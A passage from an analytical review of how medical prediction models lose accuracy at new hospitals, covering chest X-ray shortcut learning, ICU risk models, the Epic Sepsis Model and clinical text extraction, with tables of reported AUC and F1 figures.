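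The losses in the table may be gaps between each network and one trained on local X-rays, rather than drops in the same network's performance. The paper describes the internal score as the score on held-out Boston X-rays. But it gives the last network in the table an internal score of 0.793 in the NIH comparison and 0.833 in the Stanford one, although the labels are the same. The internal scores may instead come from networks trained on the NIH and Stanford X-rays.

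Better pretraining raised the outside scores but hardly changed the losses. Enlarging the images from 224 to 512 pixels on each side helped about as much, adding 0.008 to 0.015 to the outside AUC. As in the earlier tests, AUPRC fell further than AUC at Stanford, by 0.045 compared with 0.026 for the last network in the table. The researchers also tried LoRA and a much larger frozen encoder, and both did worse than full fine-tuning. But they compared these methods only on held-out X-rays from the training collections, so the results don't show which method loses the least performance elsewhere.

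Some recent studies report large losses. In *ORDER-DR*, a fine-tuned network for diabetic eye disease lost 0.115 in AUC on a second dataset. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a conventional network, ResNet-50, detected tuberculosis almost perfectly on held-out X-rays from its training source but was much less accurate on two outside collections. The researchers suspected that duplicate images were part of the problem, so they removed the likely duplicates and retrained the network. The outside scores improved by amounts that varied from run to run, but substantial gaps remained.

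The same paper could not use the VinDr-CXR dataset as an external test of the foundation model CheXficient, because CheXficient's developers had already used it. The paper also could not establish whether the developers of the other foundation models had used the test data.

A hospital can also adapt a model to its own patients. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays in Thailand, reports that local adaptation closed much of the gap in an earlier study by the same team. The team has since moved its testing from a single centre to a network of Thai hospitals.

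### Shortcut learning

The best-known explanation for losses in chest X-ray models is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature such as a chest tube instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how a hospital itself can become a shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network pretrained on ImageNet, on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

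| Fine-tuned on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

In the first two rows, which network lost more depends on the comparison. The Mount Sinai network had the larger drop, losing 0.085 when it moved to the NIH, while the NIH network lost 0.055 when it moved to Mount Sinai. But the NIH network fell further short of the local network at its new hospital, by 0.107 compared with 0.033 for the Mount Sinai network.

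When Zech and colleagues pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test patients, the network trained on both hospitals' data had an AUC of 0.931, far above its AUC at either hospital. This is an extreme case of the pooled-AUC problem, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because its patients were sicker and partly because its labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, had an AUC of 0.861.

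A network could easily learn that rule. The researchers trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

To test whether networks exploit such a difference, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same size and overall prevalence, varying only the split between the two hospitals.

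| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on internal tests. This is strong evidence that shortcuts inflate pooled internal scores. The evidence that they also harm performance elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its AUCs extend about 0.09 either way. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, despite the large difference in prevalence between them.

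Shortcuts can exist within one hospital too. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency X-rays every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). A network that used this difference would score higher on an internal test, and also on a test at another hospital with the same arrangement.

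COVID-19 made the problem much worse, because many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach by fine-tuning DenseNet-121 on 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and more than 100,000 negative images from the NIH. The model did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Although the Spanish positive and negative X-rays came from the same region, a model trained on them also did badly on the first dataset.

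DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations. Some Spanish patients had a positive COVID-19 test but a normal-looking X-ray, so the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause. They also trained a logistic regression on features from a frozen encoder, and its gap was no smaller, so the failure did not depend on full fine-tuning. When they moved a left-right marker from a COVID-19 image onto a negative one, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

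They also warn that some shortcuts still work in an external test. For example, a network can recognize a patient's sex at any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, the network can score better than chance on both without recognizing the disease.

Later research has concentrated on finding shortcuts before anyone trains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. The paper found that sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but that neither was a possible shortcut in the three datasets it tested that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues took their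 Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three, BIMCV, but combined them with negative images from a different collection, and their model still failed. Combining datasets can therefore create a shortcut even when one of them has none on its own.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software, AutoQC, that summarizes a collection and picks out images for someone to check by hand. The paper also cautions that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

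### From adults to children

Inácio and colleagues' fully fine-tuned RAD-DINO had an AUC 0.14 lower on children than on adults, but without a model trained on children for comparison, it is unclear how much of that loss better training could recover. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' results suggest that children's X-rays may be difficult even for a model trained on them. They fine-tuned networks on 7,728 X-rays of Vietnamese children aged ten or under and tested them on held-out X-rays from the same collection. The AUC was only about 0.73 to 0.74, whatever the pretraining. Larger images improved the results for adults but made almost no difference for children.

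Performance can also vary with age among adults. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet161 had an AUC of 0.88 for Stanford patients aged 40 to 64 but 0.60 for those under 40, even though it had trained on Stanford X-rays. Under-40s made up 19% of the Stanford collection. At a hospital whose patients are mostly young adults, a model could therefore perform much worse than the developers' overall internal score suggests.

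Hospitals often have few labelled X-rays of children. *Beyond the Prompt* (Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using a foundation model, MedImageInsight, to detect pneumonia in adults and children. The methods included fine-tuning, linear probing and zero-shot classification, which needs no training cases because the model compares an X-ray's features with those of written descriptions. Rewording these descriptions changed the Matthews correlation coefficient by up to 46%. When training data were scarce, zero-shot classification with several wordings combined beat both fine-tuning and linear probing by up to 43% for adults and 35% for children. These gains do not measure how much performance a model fine-tuned on adults loses on children.

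Developers can also use adult X-rays for pretraining and keep the children's X-rays for fine-tuning. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) describes a network pretrained on 224,316 adult X-rays from Stanford, fine-tuned on 4,172 X-rays of children, and tested on two other collections of children's X-rays released by the World Health Organization. Because the network adapted to children before the external test, any loss on that test comes from the change of dataset and not from the change from adults to children.

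## Measured losses in intensive care prediction

Researchers train most intensive care models from scratch on tabular records, such as ages, heart rates and laboratory results. These models have no pretrained features to distort, so their losses don't show how much fine-tuning contributes to a loss of performance. But researchers have tested many of them at a second hospital, so they are the best-measured comparison for fine-tuned models.

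### The average loss in 82 studies

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care patients, excluding models that use images or free text. Of the 572 studies found, only 84 (15%) included external validation, although the share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

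AUC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital in the 82 studies that reported it (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. About half of the results were losses of more than 0.05, and 5.5% were gains of more than 0.05. Models that predict death lost about as much as the others. These losses are similar to those in the early reviews of radiology models, where the median loss was just under 0.05.

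The average comes from a Bayesian random-effects model, which allows the true change in AUC to differ between studies. Rockenschaub and colleagues used the Hanley and McNeil formula to estimate how much of each change could be chance. Because a few losses were very large, they also assumed that the results follow a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are much more common in this distribution than in a normal one, so they have less influence on the average. For example, if five studies lost 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.39, the ordinary mean would be 0.106, but a Cauchy model would put the center near 0.04. The figure of 0.037 therefore describes a typical study rather than the worst cases. It is still lower than the median loss, which must be about 0.05 if half of the losses were larger than that. This may be because the model gives less weight to imprecise results.

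Rockenschaub and colleagues also describe the average loss as a relative decrease of 7% to 23%, without giving the formula. The figures fit the formula of Retel Helmrich and colleagues, which divides the loss by the internal AUC minus 0.5. A loss of 0.037 is then 7% for a model with an internal AUC of 1 and 23% for one with an internal AUC of 0.66. The figures can't be percentages of the whole AUC, because the same loss would then be only 3.7% and 5.6% for these two models. If this reading is right, the range reflects differences in the models' internal AUCs, not uncertainty about the loss.

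The average could be biased in either direction. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one with the best internal score. Some of that score was probably luck, which would exaggerate the drop. But researchers who plan an external test may build more robust models than those who don't, so the other 488 studies might have shown larger losses.

A serious failure can also have little effect on AUC. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AUCs fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making none on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

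### The same two datasets

Of the 84 studies, 70 (83%) used MIMIC or eICU, two public US datasets, and 36 used no other data. MIMIC, which comes from a single hospital in Boston, appears in 67 studies, 29 of which used it for external validation.

The 84 studies are therefore far from independent. If the Boston hospital has unusual patients or recording practices, this affects most of the results. The statistical model treats the studies as independent, so its interval of 0.027 to 0.052 is probably too narrow as an estimate of the average loss across hospitals in general. Only 14 studies used neither dataset, too few for the reviewers to tell whether losses differ elsewhere. The reviewers recommend choosing test hospitals that match the intended use, as *Targeted validation* does.

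### Heart surgery patients at three Dutch hospitals

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost model from scratch at each of three Dutch hospitals to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. They then tested every model at every hospital. They also trained a fourth model on pooled data from Maasstad and OLVG. The table gives the AUCs.

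| Tested at | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Amsterdam UMC model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| OLVG | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.765 | 0.711 |

Models trained at a single outside hospital had AUCs 0.003 to 0.068 lower than the local model's. The Maasstad model's AUC was only 0.012 lower at Amsterdam UMC than at Maasstad, but its gap to the local model was largest at Amsterdam UMC. Pooling data from two hospitals improved performance only slightly at the third.

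Much of the loss was among heart surgery patients. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, and at OLVG its model fell short of OLVG's own model by 0.075 for these patients but by only 0.009 for everyone else.

The OLVG model had a different problem at Amsterdam UMC. It was only about 0.02 behind the local model among heart surgery patients and among all other patients, but 0.06 behind overall. It predicted an average risk of 8.5% for heart surgery patients and 11.3% for the others, while the actual rates were 2.2% and 9.2%. Because its predictions for the two groups were too close together, it probably ranked many low-risk heart surgery patients above other patients who were at higher risk.

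The Maasstad model's average predicted risk at Amsterdam UMC was 6.8%, fairly close to the actual rate of 5.9%. But its average prediction was almost three times the actual rate for heart surgery patients (6.0% against 2.2%) and too low for the rest (7.6% against 9.2%).

### Between Dresden and Boston

Bohlen and colleagues moved six types of model between a university hospital in Dresden, Germany, and the Boston hospital, using MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. They trained all the models from scratch on 28 routine measurements. The two simplest were logistic regression and a decision tree. Two were generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each measurement. The most complex were XGBoost and a neural network.

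The table gives the smallest and largest drop in AUC among the six types (the model-specific loss, with the sign reversed).

| Prediction | Dresden model in Boston | Boston model in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.06–0.12 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.01–0.09 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Return within 72 hours | 0.01–0.10 | 0.04–0.09 |

Even the smallest drop for predicting death was larger than the average in Rockenschaub and colleagues' review. For length of stay, the Boston models did far worse in Dresden than the Dresden models did in Boston. Part of this difference arises because the best local AUC was 0.78 in Boston and 0.74 in Dresden, so a Boston model that matched the best local model in Dresden could still show a drop of almost 0.05. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that length of stay may transfer badly because it depends on hospital policy and doctors' judgment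 as well as on the patient's condition.

Differences in record-keeping can also reverse the associations a model learns. In Dresden, staff probably recorded room air as 21% oxygen for patients not on a ventilator, and the average recorded oxygen concentration was 31%, compared with 55% in Boston. The Boston models associated lower oxygen concentrations with more deaths, while the Dresden models associated them with fewer. The two hospitals' measurements covered largely the same ranges, so a check for unfamiliar values would not have revealed this problem.

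### Simple and complex models

Simpler models generally lost less. Logistic regression had the smallest drop in five of the six comparisons in the table, and the decision tree had the smallest in the other. Bohlen and colleagues' figures show XGBoost losing more than the neural network in two of the six, although they write that the neural network consistently lost the most. The model with the smallest drop did not always perform best on outside data. For predicting death, logistic regression had the smallest drop, but the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), one of the generalised additive models, had the highest outside AUC in both directions.

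Bohlen and colleagues conclude that complex models transfer worse because they learn subtle patterns peculiar to one hospital. This is plausible, but two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule. The study evaluated each model 25 times in each setting, but always with data from the same two hospitals, so its significance tests are evidence only about Dresden and Boston. The researchers also did not identify the patterns responsible. Their plots of how individual measurements affected the predictions showed that the simple and complex models had learned broadly similar relations.

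### How much local data is enough

Bohlen and colleagues tested when adding another hospital's data helps a hospital with few patients of its own. They trained models to predict death in Dresden on between 250 and 16,000 local patients, with and without another 55,832 patients from Boston. The break-even point is the number of local patients beyond which the models trained only on Dresden patients were consistently better.

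| Model | Break-even point | Expected deaths among those patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 500 | 29 |
| EBM | about 1,250 | 71 |
| XGBoost | about 4,250 | 242 |

The last column is a rough calculation from Dresden's death rate of 5.7%. A hospital where the outcome is rarer would probably need more patients.

Beyond these points, the Boston data made the models worse. Data from a more similar hospital need not have this effect. In the Dutch study, adding Maasstad's data left OLVG's AUC unchanged at 0.740. A model that reaches the break-even point is better than the version with outside data, but it may still not be good. Dam and colleagues calculated that they needed 7,300 to 8,800 patients for their own 52-input model.

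The break-even points do not apply directly to fine-tuning. Bohlen and colleagues mixed the two hospitals' patients in one training set, so 500 Dresden patients made up less than 1% of it. If they had trained a model in Boston and then fine-tuned it in Dresden, the Dresden patients would have had more influence, and the Boston data might have remained useful for longer.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

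The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a model that did worse in use than its developer's figures suggested. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It covers emergency departments and ordinary wards as well as intensive care, and updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. The first version is a logistic regression that Epic developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

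Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 on about 38,500 hospitalizations there. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flagged only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

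Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model first and that their threshold was low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and it would not have changed the AUC.

The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 partly reflects different definitions of sepsis, not only the move to a new hospital. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

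A later Michigan study found that the timing of predictions alone could produce a larger gap. HealthITAnalytics reports that the model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for only those made before a blood culture order. These figures are probably AUCs, since the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) compares the lowest with a coin toss. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. If so, the model's score at a hospital would depend partly on how early the doctors there act.

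In other evaluations, the first version of the Epic sepsis model had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, this version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, found that the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital began using the score for screening. This is consistent with the Michigan AUC, because even a weak score could save lives if it led staff to check patients sooner. But a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't rule out that other improvements in care explain the difference, and Cull and colleagues say more rigorous studies are needed.

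### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
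|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The first version had per-stay AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites, and the second did better at all four. The results are consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. However, all four health systems had trained the model on their own earlier patients, so this tested local models over time and was not a strict external validation. For the same reason, the second version's better performance is not good evidence that complex models transfer well.

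Wong and colleagues describe the local training as fine-tuning. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe a process closer to training from scratch. Epic fixed the model's design and inputs, and their health system, Mass General Brigham, trained it on about 250,000 local encounters.

Wong and colleagues could not measure how much local training helped, because none of the four systems tested the model without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUC per stay was 0.86, within the range of the locally trained versions. This suggests that the general version can transfer well, but comparing different hospitals can't show what local training would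 have added.

Tuttle and colleagues also found an AUC of only 0.62 when they evaluated each prediction separately. They argue that the usual per-stay calculation overstates the model's performance. That calculation uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, so they have few chances to get a high score.

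Dutta and colleagues' locally trained version also predicted sepsis within eight hours, with an AUC of 0.84 per prediction. Local training and the method of calculation may each explain some of the difference from 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. An AUC that pools all predictions also increases if a model gives higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis most often begins.

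The second version's measured performance still depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same 198,494 encounters and found an AUC per stay of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The 0.09 spread is more than twice the average loss in Rockenschaub and colleagues' review. Performance also varied within the health system, where the AUC per prediction for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

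## Measured losses in clinical text

Developers of software that reads clinical notes usually fine-tune a pretrained language model, so their studies provide more direct evidence about fine-tuned models than the intensive care studies do. Most of these models do extraction, which means marking the drugs, diseases or tests that a note mentions so that a hospital can search or count them.

### What differs between hospitals' notes

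Doctors can describe the same patient in different words. For *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* (2025), Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues had ten Japanese doctors each rewrite the same ten exam cases as progress notes, which record a patient's condition during a hospital stay. The notes used both the Japanese name and the English abbreviation SAH for one kind of brain haemorrhage.

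Hospitals also have different record software and documentation rules. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, compared breast cancer records from the University of Minnesota and the Mayo Clinic. Sentences averaged 25.5 words at Minnesota and 18.0 at Mayo. The two collections had a word-use similarity of 0.54, where 1 means identical. For phrases that describe the cancer itself, such as its stage or size, similarity averaged 0.91 and was lowest for the tumour's location, at 0.74. Some of the difference between 0.54 and 0.91 is unavoidable, since there are only a few ways to write which breast has the tumour.

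A change in document type can also reduce performance. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, while a SOAP note divides one assessment into the patient's account, the findings, the doctor's judgment and the plan. A model fine-tuned on one type may rely on headings that the other lacks.

Two hospitals can annotate the same kind of notes by different rules. One may count a suspected disease as a disease, or include "severe" in a disease's name, while the other does not. This is annotation shift, as with the X-ray labels.

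### Exact and partial matches

Extraction studies mostly report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's marked phrases that are right) with recall (the share of true mentions that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A strict score counts a phrase as correct only if it starts and ends exactly where the annotators' phrase does, while a lenient score accepts any overlap. Suppose some notes contain 100 mentions of symptoms. A model marks 80 of them exactly, marks 15 with a wrong boundary ("swelling" instead of "swelling of the left ankle") and misses five. Its strict F1 is 0.82 and its lenient F1 is 0.97. A new hospital's habit of including the body part could lower a model's strict F1 by 0.15 even if the model missed no additional symptoms.

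### From public American notes to a Pakistani hospital

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing equitable use of large language models for clinical decision support*, fine-tuned four medical language models on public collections of American notes and tested them on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital. They also tuned each model on 120 of the hospital's own notes. The first task, scored with F1, was to mark medical problems, tests and treatments. The second, scored with ROUGE-L, was to answer questions about a note. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. Each cell gives F1, then ROUGE-L.

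| Model | Public notes, tuned on public notes | Pakistani notes, tuned on public notes | Pakistani notes, tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.90 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.84 |

The models lost 0.15 to 0.26 in F1 and 0.35 to 0.64 in ROUGE-L. Local tuning recovered 70% to 79% of the F1 loss and 78% to 86% of the ROUGE-L loss. Losses were similar, at 0.16 to 0.19, on a second extraction task with nine kinds of drug information. However, two of the four models have identical results in Pakistan on this task, probably because of a copying error.

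Hasheminasab and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign of bias in models developed on data from rich countries. That may be part of the explanation, but the models tuned in Pakistan did just as badly on the American notes, with F1 scores of 0.42 to 0.62.

The annotation may also differ. On Pakistani notes, the precision of all four American-tuned models fell more than their recall, so they marked too much by the local annotators' standards. On American notes, the recall of all four Pakistani-tuned models fell more than their precision, so they marked too little. More generous marking by the American annotators would produce this pattern, but differences in the notes themselves could too.

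The size of the loss depends heavily on the metric. GatorTron's F1 fell by 0.26, but its accuracy, the share of words with the right label, fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. Most words in a note are not part of any problem, test or treatment, and accuracy includes the words that a model correctly labels as none of these.

ROUGE-L has the opposite weakness, in that it gives low scores to correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the reference answer is "metformin 500 mg twice daily" and a model answers "500 mg of metformin two times a day", the answer scores about 0.31. Tuning teaches a model how the reference answers are worded as well as how to find them, so some of the loss between collections, and some of the recovery after local tuning, probably comes from wording.

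The researchers also tested ChatGPT, a general model, without tuning it. In Pakistan, its extraction accuracy (0.91) was higher than that of the American-tuned models (0.85 to 0.89) but lower than that of the locally tuned ones (0.93 to 0.95). The order was the same for question answering there, where ChatGPT scored 0.74. On the nine kinds of drug information, ChatGPT had the lowest accuracy of any model. Its F1 was 0.91 in Pakistan, higher than the locally tuned models' F1, and 0.77 on the American notes. But its recall equals its accuracy in every extraction test, which suggests that its scores are averages over words while the other models' scores are for whole phrases. If so, its F1 scores can't be compared with theirs.

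### From case reports to progress notes

Shimizu and colleagues measured the effect of changing the document type. They fine-tuned two models to mark disease names in 148 published Japanese case reports, then tested them on the 100 progress notes that the ten doctors had written. They also fine-tuned the models on the notes and tested them on the case reports. One model was BERT, an older masked language model, which learns in pretraining to fill in hidden words. The other, tuned with LoRA, was a version of Llama 3.1, a much larger model that generates text. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o, a general model, with instructions and one annotated example. The scores are strict F1 out of 100.

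| | Reports to reports | Reports to progress notes | Progress notes to progress notes | Progress notes to reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| BERT, tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 53.4 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |

The fine-tuned Llama lost 8.6 points and the fine-tuned BERT lost 13.9 when tested on progress notes instead of case reports. GPT-4o lost only 3.5, so the progress notes were probably not much harder in themselves. Both fine-tuned models still scored well above GPT-4o on the unfamiliar notes.

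The losses in the reverse direction were larger, 14.7 points for Llama and 24.2 for BERT, but the internal test there was probably too easy. The 100 progress notes describe only ten cases. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a case together when they split the notes, the training set included other doctors' descriptions of nearly every test case. The same problem occurs when slices of one patient's brain scan are in both the training and test sets.

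BERT's lower score on progress notes came entirely from false positives. It found slightly more of the diseases than Llama (recall of 70.7% compared with 68.9%), but only 51.8% of the phrases it marked were right, compared with 70.8% for Llama. For example, BERT marked "tumor markers" and "platelets" as diseases. It also often marked only part of a phrase, which strict scoring counts as an error. The two human annotators also sometimes disagreed about where a phrase began or ended. In a sample of ten notes, they agreed on the exact phrase in 61 of 87 cases and on an overlapping one in 71.

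The experiment is good evidence that this version of Llama transfers better than this version of BERT, but it doesn't show why, because the models differ in size, pretraining data, tuning method and the way they mark diseases. It also didn't test the models at a new hospital, since the doctors wrote the progress notes for the study. Both models' scores varied more between the ten cases than between the ten doctors, so unfamiliar diseases may be a bigger problem than unfamiliar writing styles.

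### From Minnesota to the Mayo Clinic

Zhou and colleagues tested CancerBERT, a model developed in Minnesota, at a second institution, Mayo. The model extracts eight traits of a breast cancer, such as its stage, grade and location. Annotators at both institutions followed the same guidelines. The researchers first tested the model at Mayo unchanged, then tuned it further on Mayo's annotated documents and tested it again.

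| Model tested at Mayo | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota model, unchanged | 0.864 | 0.906 |
| Minnesota model, tuned further at Mayo | 0.925 | 0.947 |
| Mayo's own model | 0.932 | 0.952 |

Further tuning on only about 100 annotated documents closed about 90% of the gap to the local model. The local model had learned from the same annotated documents and differed mainly in its pretraining, which used about five million Mayo documents. The small remaining gap therefore suggests that a hospital with some annotated notes gains little from pretraining its own model. The result does not show that Minnesota's annotations were useful at Mayo. Testing that would require a model with Minnesota's pretraining and only Mayo's annotations.

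Lenient F1 rose by 0.041 and strict F1 by 0.061, so about a third of the improvement in strict F1 came from better boundaries. Boundaries had a much larger effect on the scores for the tumour's location. At Mayo, another version of the Minnesota model, with a different list of added vocabulary, had a strict F1 of 0.186 and a lenient F1 of 0.742 for location. It usually found the right place in the text but rarely marked exactly the same words as the annotators.

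Tuning did not always fix this. In the version shown in the table, it lowered strict F1 for location from 0.709 to 0.601, while lenient F1 rose slightly. The Mayo annotations may not have been consistent enough to learn from. One person did most of them, and when two people annotated the same documents, they agreed less than the Minnesota annotators had (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

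The researchers also replaced the cancer terms in Minnesota's test documents with Mayo terms that never appeared in Minnesota's annotations. CancerBERT's strict F1 on these documents was 0.616, far below its 0.864 on real Mayo documents. Two older kinds of model, which started with only pretrained word vectors, scored 0.354 and 0.210. CancerBERT evidently relied more on context than they did, but it still depended a good deal on having seen the term before. Transfer to the real Mayo documents was easier because the two institutions mostly use the same terms.

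### Readmission at four New York hospitals

Predicting an outcome from a note is a different problem, because the note does not contain the answer. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, describe an early attempt at this with ClinicLLM, a BERT model pretrained on 7.2 million notes from one New York health system. They fine-tuned it on admission notes from four hospitals to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days of leaving. They compared this shared model with four local models, each tuned on a single hospital's notes. The test notes came from new patients in the second half of 2021, after the tuning period.

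| Hospital | Local notes for tuning | AUC, shared model | AUC, local model | Calibration error, shared | Calibration error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

All four hospitals supplied notes for both pretraining and tuning, so this is not external validation. Even so, the shared model performed close to chance at Hospital 4. That hospital's notes made up only 2% of the shared tuning data and, like the Dresden patients mixed in with Boston's, probably had little influence on the model.

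Unfamiliar language is an unlikely cause, because ClinicLLM predicted hidden words in the later notes about equally well at all four hospitals. Chance may have contributed. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of later notes as of earlier ones, its test set had only about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, which makes its AUC of 0.512 uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The gain from local tuning there is therefore uncertain too. The improvement in calibration looks more dependable because it occurred at three of the four hospitals.

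A random split would have hidden the problem, because the shared model's AUC at Hospital 4 was 0.709 on notes from the tuning period. Rahman and colleagues also tried adding similar notes from the other hospitals to those of Hospitals 3 and 4. This raised AUC by about 0.04 at both hospitals on the random split but lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 on later patients. A developer who tested only on a random split would therefore have adopted a method that made the model worse in use.

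### Small Italian models on unfamiliar datasets

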